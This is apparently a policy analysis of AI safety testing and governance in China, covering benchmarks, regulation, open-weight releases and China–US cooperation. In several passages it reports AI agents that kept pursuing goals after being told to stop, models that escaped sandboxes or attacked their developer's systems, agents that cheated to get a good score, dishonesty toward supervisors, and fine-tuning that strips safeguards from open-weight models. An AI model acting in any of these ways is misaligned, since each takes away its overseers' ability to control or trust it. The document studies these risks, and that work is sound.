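Zeng Yi's group has run the broadest of these tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety into 94 risks under 20 headings. Seven headings cover basic safety, such as privacy, illegal use and agents that get out of control. Five cover newer dangers, including robots, AI in science and catastrophic risks, and eight cover uses in particular industries. The group tested 22 models with ordinary prompts and five kinds of jailbreak, and recorded how often each model failed.

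Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest overall among the 18 models tested, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent. Jailbreaks changed the order considerably. The Llama models looked safe when the testers asked directly for something harmful, but jailbreaks raised their failure rate on basic safety at least severalfold, while Claude's rate sometimes fell.

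Nearly all the models did well on basic content and industrial uses, but much worse on agents, science, manipulation and existential risks. When acting as agents, some kept pursuing their goal after a human told them to stop. This result is more useful than the ranking. If every heading counts equally, finance and education together have twice the weight of catastrophic risk, so a model could rank near the top and still ignore an instruction to shut down.

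Tong and colleagues also found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 built for longer reasoning was less safe than the standard one, and took this as evidence that better reasoning tends to make models less safe. One pair of models can't establish that, because DeepSeek may have put less safety training into the specialised version.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is the closest thing China has to a regular public bulletin on severe risks. It covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper have reported on it.

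The Monitor's risk index rises with a model's score for capability at potentially dangerous work and falls with its score for safety. For misuse, safety mostly means refusing harmful requests. For loss of control, the Monitor uses signs such as honesty, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions to the people supervising it.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the two interact. Suppose that risk equals capability multiplied by the share of full marks for safety that a model fails to get. (Concordia AI may weight the scores differently.)

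| | Capability | Safety | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 60 × 0.20 | 12 |
| Model B, equally capable but less safe | 60 | 50 | 60 × 0.50 | 30 |
| Model A a year later, more capable and no safer | 90 | 80 | 90 × 0.20 | 18 |

Model B is two and a half times as risky as Model A, though it is no better at dangerous work. Model A's risk rises by half in a year even though its safeguards haven't got worse. To bring its risk back to 12, its developer would have to raise its safety score to almost 87.

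Concordia AI tested models for honesty using a benchmark called MASK in its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. On a measure of safeguards, 40 percent of models scored above 80 and 20 percent scored below 60.

On 29 May 2026, AI Safety in China announced first-quarter results showing that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent, and customers and regulators notice when it complies. Honesty is harder to train because developers first have to establish what the model "believes". If capability keeps growing while honesty stays the same, the risk rises, as the calculation for Model A shows.

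The next update, a second version of the Monitor that Concordia AI launched at WAIC on 19 July, was more alarming. Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from changes to the tests, since the platform changed at the same time. The index also has no natural unit, so a tripled score doesn't mean that a disaster is three times as likely. But the increase is consistent with what companies were finding in their own models that summer.

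### Chinese and American models on the same tests

Models' abilities and safeguards need to be compared separately. The best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones at hacking in early 2026, but three Chinese models scored higher than Google's. The British institute later found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, which suggests a similar gap. The leading American models would therefore have been more dangerous than the Chinese ones if their safeguards had failed.

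Their safeguards were also better. Anthropic's models came first in the Beijing ranking, and Concordia AI found that only the Claude and GPT families scored above 80 on safeguards in all its tests. DeepSeek's position is less clear. Zeng's group put it close to GPT, but if Concordia AI tested any DeepSeek models, its finding means that at least one scored below 80 on some test. The two groups used different tests and model versions, so both could be right.

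A Beijing city institute and a Beijing-based organisation both ranked American models highest for safety, so neither seems to be adjusting its results to please the Chinese government.

Refusal tests still overstate the safety of Chinese models, because many of them are open-weight and attackers can download them and train away their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote as a companion to the Shanghai framework, explains that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Researchers have recovered supposedly deleted knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Once a skilled team publishes an altered model, ordinary users can run it without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves.

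For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most dangerous version that somebody could make from a model, and to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Jailbreak tests don't do this because they change only the prompt, not the model. Removing dangerous material before training seems to be the most lasting measure, because nobody can reactivate something the model never learned, although a user could still supply the missing information later.

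### Who can demand a model before release

None of the four testers is known to have the Cyberspace Administration's power to demand a model. CAICT invites companies to register, tests their products in June and July, and gives them certificates. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. Zhang said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

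Evaluators don't need legal power to get access to models. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an American non-profit evaluation group with no legal authority over them, examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Chinese companies could already give the Shanghai laboratory or Concordia AI the same access, but none is known to have done so.

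Chinese AI companies also publish little about their own tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The percentage overstates the problem, because the 857 must include many small or old models that posed no severe risk. Companies may also test in private. But nine models with results by release day is still very few for an industry that includes Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

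Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for a stricter approach in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report from November. They argue that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set the thresholds in advance. They assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation and verification. China's record looks similar, with many institutions but few tests before release.

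### Releases that a test result delayed

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and used the delay to strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

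This is evidence that severe-risk testing can affect a Chinese release. But the company decided to run the tests, chose the partners and set the length of the delay. It had also deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the result can't have been a complete surprise. The two-week delay gives defenders time to fix some of the flaws the model has found. Unless the company changes the model or decides not to publish the weights, they will be no safer once they are public.

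MiniMax went further in December with M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. In the company's own tests, M4 could break published encryption schemes, escape from a sandbox and attack MiniMax's systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, reported that MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and would offer the restricted abilities separately to a few Chinese research institutions. Restricting an ability is a stronger response than a short delay if the restriction survives further training by people who download the model.

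Tse and colleagues propose a framework for making such decisions in advance. A developer may publish the weights of a model rated green, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The scheme would be more convincing if Z.ai had announced beforehand which result would lead to a longer delay or to no release.

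### Laboratories that both build and judge models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory left its own InternLM models out of both editions of its risk analysis. This avoids part of its conflict of interest, since the lab can't rate its own models too favorably, but it also means that one of China's main safety testers has published no ratings of its own models on its own scale.

The laboratory's influence over the standards is also growing. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, with the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as one of four vice-chairs. The group's leaders know the subject as well as anyone in China, but a laboratory that builds models, tests competitors' models and leads the drafting of standards could favour its own methods at every stage, even unintentionally.

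The open-weight framework has a similar weakness. Z.ai, whose business depends on releasing open-weight models, helped write it and provides its main Chinese example of good practice. The framework doesn't cover loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse. This may be right, but nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model, and Z.ai's commercial interest could bias its judgment of whether that matters.

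It would help if a second laboratory repeated the tests, which is unusually easy in China. Zeng's group could download the same version of Qwen or DeepSeek that the Shanghai laboratory used, run the same tasks and publish any differences. Repeating the tests could have exposed the contradiction over firewalls.

### Evidence that would settle the question

CAICT could provide the most informative evidence by publishing named models' results from the frontier part of its new benchmark. It works for a ministry, already has the companies' attention, and has written the categories. If it keeps publishing mainly about hallucinations and coding, the sceptics' view that Chinese testing is mostly about compliance will look stronger.

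Unpublished tests are harder to assess. The Cyberspace Administration or a security agency may already test whether models can help with weapons and keep the results secret, as the American government does with some of its own tests. A copy of the questions that companies must answer before registration would show whether such tests take place, as would a company's account of a release that officials delayed over hacking or biology.

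The hardest test for the network would be a dispute with a developer over whether a model is safe to release. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory found that an unreleased Alibaba model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and Alibaba disagreed. If Alibaba still had to delay the release, that would be strong evidence that the network does the work of an institute.

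## Whether expert warnings change Chinese rules and company practice

China's leaders now talk about the risk of losing control of AI, and a national standards committee has included that risk in its guidance. The speeches and guidance reflect experts' concerns but require little of developers. Few Chinese rules impose duties on companies because their models might help someone build a weapon or might escape human control.

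### What the leaders have said

The Politburo, made up of about two dozen top party officials, holds regular study sessions at which an outside expert lectures. In April 2025, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured on AI. Three months later, according to Concordia AI, Zheng warned at WAIC that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. So at least one person who fears loss of control has briefed China's most powerful officials. The party publishes only summaries of these sessions, so it is unclear whether Zheng raised the danger in April.

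Another session, in January 2026, covered future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's forum that Xi Jinping warned about loss of control at that session, though not about AI in particular.

In his keynote speech at WAIC in July, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the official English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The summary omits the phrase "loss of control", but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) quotes Xi as saying at the end of the speech that China should "improve measures to guard against loss of control". That phrase is more informative because it names a way that things could go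 wrong, whereas Chinese documents have called for human control since the science ministry's ethical norms of 2021.

Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' fear that a system may pursue aims its makers never intended. "Controllable" has long been used in Chinese AI policy to mean, variously, political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, points to a broader worry that people will hand over their judgement and power to machines. Arcesati finds one hint of a more technical concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

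Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses on where the same phrase appears in the speech. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list. Xi put it near the front, and had already given it more room at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models have become good. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the underlying models as distant and regulate only the applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign audiences that it takes the dangers seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

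The two readings are compatible, but Lu's better explains the timing. Chinese scientists had warned about loss of control for years before Xi took up the subject, so the warnings alone can't explain why he did so in 2026. By then, Chinese models had improved and there had been a run of alarming incidents in American laboratories. The experts may have supplied the words and the explanation once the leaders wanted them.

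In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to be set up soon to prevent and control AI risks, writing in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration. Chen began with political security, but China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen also described how AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems. The Straits Times reported that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of systems that could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

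A security minister can understand why a foreign hacking tool is dangerous without help from scientists. In Chen's case, the influence of American model releases is easier to see than that of Chinese scientists.

The best evidence that scientists' warnings influence China's leaders is the order in which official statements appeared. In September 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. Experts and lower-level officials put the idea into an official document 16 months before Xi's first known reference to loss of control, as one would expect if warnings were moving up through the system. This is not proof, because Xi could have learned of the danger from many other places.

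### What the law requires

AI companies' main duty is still to register their services before public release, and the required tests are mostly for forbidden content. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory doesn't need approval, however capable it is.

The lead drafters of two proposed AI laws wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises. They explain that China regulates AI service providers and exempts research and the open release of models. They approve of this because it leaves room for innovation, but they also see "extreme risks" in the misuse of open models and suggest a more cautious approach to the most advanced ones.

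Binding rules issued in April 2026 for AI companions, chatbots that keep up an emotional relationship with the user, show what the government will and won't impose. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies banned companies from offering virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. The agencies softened other parts of their draft. For instance, when a user seems suicidal, a company must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but no longer has to put a human in charge of the conversation. The agencies went from draft to final text in about four months, so they can evidently move fast on a harm they recognise, but nothing comparable exists for weapons or loss of control.

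The second rule may matter more because, unlike registration, it covers research that the public never sees. The industry ministry and nine other bodies now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry dropped that condition.

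Its effect will depend on supporting standards that CAICT and another standards institute plan to write. If those standards required the committees to ask whether a project could produce a model that improves itself or helps with weapons, addressing an expert warning would become a duty at the stage where it is most useful. But a company's project would usually be judged by the company's own committee. An organisation can instead send the review to an outside service centre, and CAICT has said it may set one up.

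| Text | Does it bind companies? | What it covers of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services, since 2023 | Yes | Little; the tests are mainly for content |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes | Depends on standards still to come |
| AI companion rules, in force since July 2026 | Yes | None; they concern emotional harm and children |
| AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Adds no duties | General support for monitoring risks |
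| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines only | Agents that act improperly or slip out of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Loss of control and AI-aided hacking, among others |
| Export catalogue, October 2026 | Registration of exports, yes; the controls are a draft | AI hacking tools |
| Expert drafts of an AI law, 2026 | No | Extreme risks, most clearly in two of the three |

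In the table, the rules that companies must follow mostly concern content, children and procedure, and none of the texts that discuss catastrophe are binding.

Regulators have moved fastest in response to a product that many people were already using. Early in 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning about it. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team followed, and then the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 drafted advice on installing and removing the software. AI Safety in China expects the episode to speed up agent standards that were already in preparation. Scientists had written about the dangers of autonomous agents for years, but several agencies acted within weeks only when a popular program had visible security holes. The scientists'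 earlier work still mattered, because officials in a hurry use the drafts and tests that already exist.

### The safety framework and the people who write it

Among official texts, TC260's framework reflects the experts' concerns most visibly. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained the new version on the Cyberspace Administration's website. According to China Daily, Wang called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance and wrote that it was meant to protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity. The regulator was evidently willing to have a researcher from a CnAISDA member institution say this more or less on its behalf.

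Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. It gives AI agents and robots their own headings and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 describes models that broke out of test environments and got into real systems outside them, and it wants research on shared norms for catastrophic risks. The committee also calls promoting innovation the "first priority", so it is unlikely to recommend a slowdown.

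The wording of version 3.0 shows Xi's influence. Its principle on loss of control repeats his July list almost word for word: laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response, and AI that always stays under human control. The preface also refers to the four questions about AI that Xi asked in Shanghai. A committee will naturally quote the leader once he has spoken, whatever its experts think. The 2024 and 2025 versions are better evidence that experts shaped the text, because they came out before Xi had mentioned loss of control.

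It is hard to say which experts contributed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee worked under the regulator's guidance with two of the regulator's support bodies, and with research institutes and companies that the notice doesn't name.

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Chinese television that regulators could still judge a company against it, and that following it could win customers' trust (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Pressure from regulators is plausible because a company needs their approval for its next product, but there is no known case of a regulator penalising a company for neglecting the parts on severe risks. The framework may also preview technical standards and perhaps regulations, according to a Carnegie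 Endowment analysis of version 2.0.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical. It argues that academics debate AI governance intensely but have little effect on policy, while the Cyberspace Administration avoids new binding rules and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. The companion rules have since shown that the regulator will still write binding law, but the description holds for severe risks.

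Guidance is most likely to become mandatory through standards. The content standard began as a technical document, and companies now use it to prepare for compulsory registration. A test of whether models help with hacking or biology could follow the same route, unless it is dropped first, as deception and biological weapons were from the content standard.

TC260's working group on AI safety, which Zhou Bowen chairs, would write such a test. One of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT. The others come from organisations that deal with hackers and crime: the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

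At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year: grading the security of AI applications, assessing the maturity of organisations' security, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list did not include weapons or loss of control as separate subjects. The committee must have prepared most of it before the group first met, so the next plan will be a better test of Zhou's influence. In January 2025, TC260 published a blueprint of the standards it intended to write, but it has not yet revised the blueprint to match the newer frameworks.

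The committee's 90-page report on agents gives some idea of what to expect. It sets out 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data and tools used without permission, but the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

Concordia AI has joined the working group, which is probably the clearest documented link between the independent part of the safety community and the writing of Chinese rules. Membership gives the organisation a part in the discussions, and a later comparison of drafts might show whether its proposals are kept.

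### Three drafts of an AI law

China has no general AI law, but three groups of legal scholars have each drafted one. In 2026, two of the groups gave more attention to extreme risks.

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published ten planned changes to their "Model Law". One would require developers to monitor and assess the risks of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, and to take technical measures against catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. Another would extend these duties to agents. A group around the China University of Political Science and Law argued that AI's risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as it becomes more capable. The group wants emergency procedures, safety standards for frontier models and accountability when something goes badly wrong.

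The third draft, from Nanjing University, is only 13 pages. It would ban a few uses, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and leave most of the detail to later regulations.

These texts have no official standing. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Academy's draft is independent research that neither the national legislature's standing committee nor the State Council requested. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". Four months later Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, a stage that comes well before drafting a law.

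Still, the drafts would make expert influence unusually easy to check, because they set out in legal language what the scholars want. If the government ever published a bill, anyone could see whether it still included the clause on catastrophic risk.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed voluntary commitments on severe risks through CAICT's industry alliance. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set on agents. No outside body is known to check whether the companies keep any of these commitments.

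The international commitments are more demanding. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and to state in it the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

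None of the three Chinese companies is known to have published such a framework by the deadline. The nearest thing since then is a framework for open-weight models that Z.ai staff wrote with Concordia AI in 2026. It is a proposal for the industry, whereas the Seoul promise required each company to commit itself in advance.

Companies have changed their practices more than their promises. There was little to report a year earlier, but in August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, and in December MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities. In October, AI Safety in China reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's measures against agents that cheat to get a good score, and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's model, Kimi.

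It is unclear whether Chinese experts caused this. In Kimi's case, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits, a finding Webster cited in August. News of Moonshot's limits came at the end of October, about two weeks after the government proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. Moonshot may have been responding to the foreign testers, its own government, customers or its own researchers, and the order of events is not enough to determine which.

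The connection is closer at Z.ai, whose staff worked directly with Concordia AI. But their joint framework cites the GLM-5.3 release as an example, so it was published too late to have caused the delay, though the two organisations may well have discussed the subject earlier. There is good evidence that companies have had contact with the safety community and have changed their behaviour, but only weak evidence that the contact led to the changes.

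### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for Chinese policy because the rules apply to services, and people can run a released model without one. A company that publishes a model's weights must register any public chatbot it runs in China, and another Chinese company that builds a public app on those weights must register the app. But someone who downloads the weights to a private computer in another country does not have to register anything, and can remove the safeguards that the regulator checked in the chatbot.

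TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove, weaken or get around the safeguards of open models, and that a developer can't repair every copy. Chinese companies still release open models. Webster infers that Beijing did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since it could have stopped their release.

Part of the explanation is that openness serves China well. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5 percent of America's computing power. Free models let developers around the world improve Chinese technology and Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to it. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run an open model on their own machines, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that government support has contributed substantially to the success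 of these models but is not guaranteed to last.

Chinese experts also made the safety argument to Webster that American companies are some months ahead and will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. This works only for models that haven't been released, because nobody can recall a model already on the internet if a danger turns up later, for example because someone finds a better way to retrain it.

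An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little, because few people have enough computers to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. Most individuals don't for now, but a criminal group could rent them. The argument also considers only threats to China, and Zhipu depends on open releases.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A ban seems more likely to follow a cyber disaster that others traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen. Even then, officials might only require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data.

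Legal scholars have proposed to act sooner:

- Chen Bing of Nankai University, speaking at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, wanted three tiers. Developers would simply file a notice for basic models. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology that bears on national security would mostly stay closed.
- Huang Li would forbid the release of any weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.
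- Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University want a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models, with stricter treatment for models that are both capable and easy to spread.

The government began to act in July. According to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026), the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release. Just over a week later, Xi said at WAIC that countries should encourage open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took this to mean that China wasn't ready to give up open models, but she expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

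On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Installing a model that contains restricted technology on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

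China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) immediately required companies to register before transferring a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

The draft restricts open models only lightly. It exempts technology that is already public, and a company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence. According to Xinhua, the company could then go ahead almost as soon as it had filed. The draft would have changed little for GLM-5.3. The model's main danger is its skill at finding vulnerabilities, which is on the restricted list, so Z.ai could presumably have filed and published. The weights were public by 22 October anyway, so the controls no longer applied to them.

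The ban on malicious-code technology could be more restrictive, because an automatic licence can't help a company export something that is banned from export. Its effect depends largely on whether the ministry would apply it to general models that can write good malware or only to tools built for that purpose. The second seems more likely, because the ministry insists that most AI technology will remain free to export.

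China's export catalogue has sorted technologies into banned and restricted ones for years, so the draft's banned, restricted and free categories are weak evidence that Chen Bing's three tiers influenced it. The details also differ from what the scholars proposed. The ministry offers an automatic licence where Chen wanted a security assessment, and it would allow developers to release a model that finds vulnerabilities after a filing, which Huang would forbid. The filing could still be useful, because the government would learn about a release beforehand and officials could later attach a safety test to it.

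In describing how the plans were drafted, a commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk of losing control of AI and repeated Xi's phrase about human control. The spokesperson also said that research bodies and industry associations had assessed the plans in depth, and that the ministry had listened to the main companies. The ministry justified the plans in the experts' language, but the exemptions are close to what the companies would have wanted. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the main question now is whether the final catalogue will keep the licence for open-sourcing automatic.

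## Whether the networks bring China into international cooperation

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. The Chinese and American governments took another two and a half years to agree that they should warn each other about AI incidents. The AI safety institutes would probably do any joint testing of models, but they had formed an international network without China.

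### What scientists have agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior scientists from China and the West together for a few days at a time, and usually end in a short joint statement. The Beijing Academy of AI hosted the March 2024 meeting, where participants agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
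- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The other rules depend on the one about misleading people, because a model that hides its abilities can pass any test. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to judgement, so the scientists also asked for methods to turn the red lines into tests before any model came close to crossing them. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and governments to register the largest training runs.

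Later meetings discussed in more detail how this might work. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for countries to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on ways to verify each other's claims about their AI systems. They also wanted developers to make a safety case before deploying any model above a set level of capability. Participants in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Tsinghua experts were among those who signed another declaration in London in 2026.

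None of these statements bound a government or a company. MiniMax's M4, which could break out of a sandbox and attack the company's own systems, comes close to the red line on cyberattacks. Whether M4 crossed it depends on how much damage such an attack would do outside a test, and no one is responsible for making that judgment.

The dialogues may have influenced how Chinese institutions talk about AI. At its launch, CnAISDA asked for scientific agreement on red lines, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses red lines in its risk framework. Xue Lan, who has signed some of the statements, has compared such limits to the rules against nuclear proliferation. This is only moderate evidence, because "red line" was already a stock phrase in Chinese policy, used for example for the minimum area of farmland the country must keep.

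Chinese institutions also did much of the organising. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both members of CnAISDA, helped convene the 2025 meeting. The Beijing Academy of AI is also a member, but it hosted its meeting 11 months before CnAISDA existed, so the members evidently didn't need the association to work with foreign scientists.

The International AI Safety Reports, which Yoshua Bengio leads, are easier for officials to use. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, and they make no policy recommendations. The first full report came out in January 2025. About 30 governments nominated experts to its advisory panel, on which Zeng Yi represented China. A second report followed in February 2026.

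The international report seems to have readers outside China's AI safety community. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. The think tank has readers whom a computer scientist would struggle to reach. Its essay cited the international report to argue that AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. The essay also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems, and argued that only China and the United States could lead a response.

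### The institutes' network and the trade blacklist

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. China is not known to have joined.

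The new name fits what the network mostly does. Its members run the same tests on the same models and try to find out why their results differ. A Chinese institute could have been useful in one 2025 exercise, when members checked whether the safeguards of two models held up in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese.

CnAISDA would be an awkward member of a network devoted to measurement, because it has published no test results of its own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published such results and would fit better, but it can't speak for China, as CnAISDA is meant to. It might work for CnAISDA to hold China's seat and send the laboratory's engineers to the exercises. The United States would presumably have a say in this.

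Singapore, a member of the network, has been more willing to work with China directly. It has done joint red-teaming with the Beijing Academy of AI, which belongs to CnAISDA. This is probably the closest the two groups have come to testing models together, but the arrangement was between Singapore and the academy, and CnAISDA had no known part in it.

American institutions would find it much harder to do the same, because the academy is on the US Entity List. The list's restrictions also cover transfers of technology outside the United States, so Singapore could not freely pass a controlled American testing tool to the academy either. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025.

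The rules generally don't cover material that is already public, so American and Chinese testers can most easily share published benchmarks and free testing software. Unpublished tests for severe risks are the hardest to share, but unpublished tests are often better because public questions may have been in the models' training data.

### Geneva and the two-year gap

A participant in the Biden administration's diplomacy recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China's initial response to discussing AI risks with Washington was "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and thought competition over AI was intensifying. On this account, they changed their approach when they saw that the world expected the two strongest powers to lead, and that talking had little downside for China. If so, Beijing's agreement to talk is weak evidence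 of how worried it was.

The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment agrees with McGuire that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls.

The mismatch is a good argument for a body like CnAISDA. In May 2024, China had people at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere who could have discussed extreme risks with the American experts, but it had no recognised body that could send them. CnAISDA could now fill that gap if the Chinese government wanted it to.

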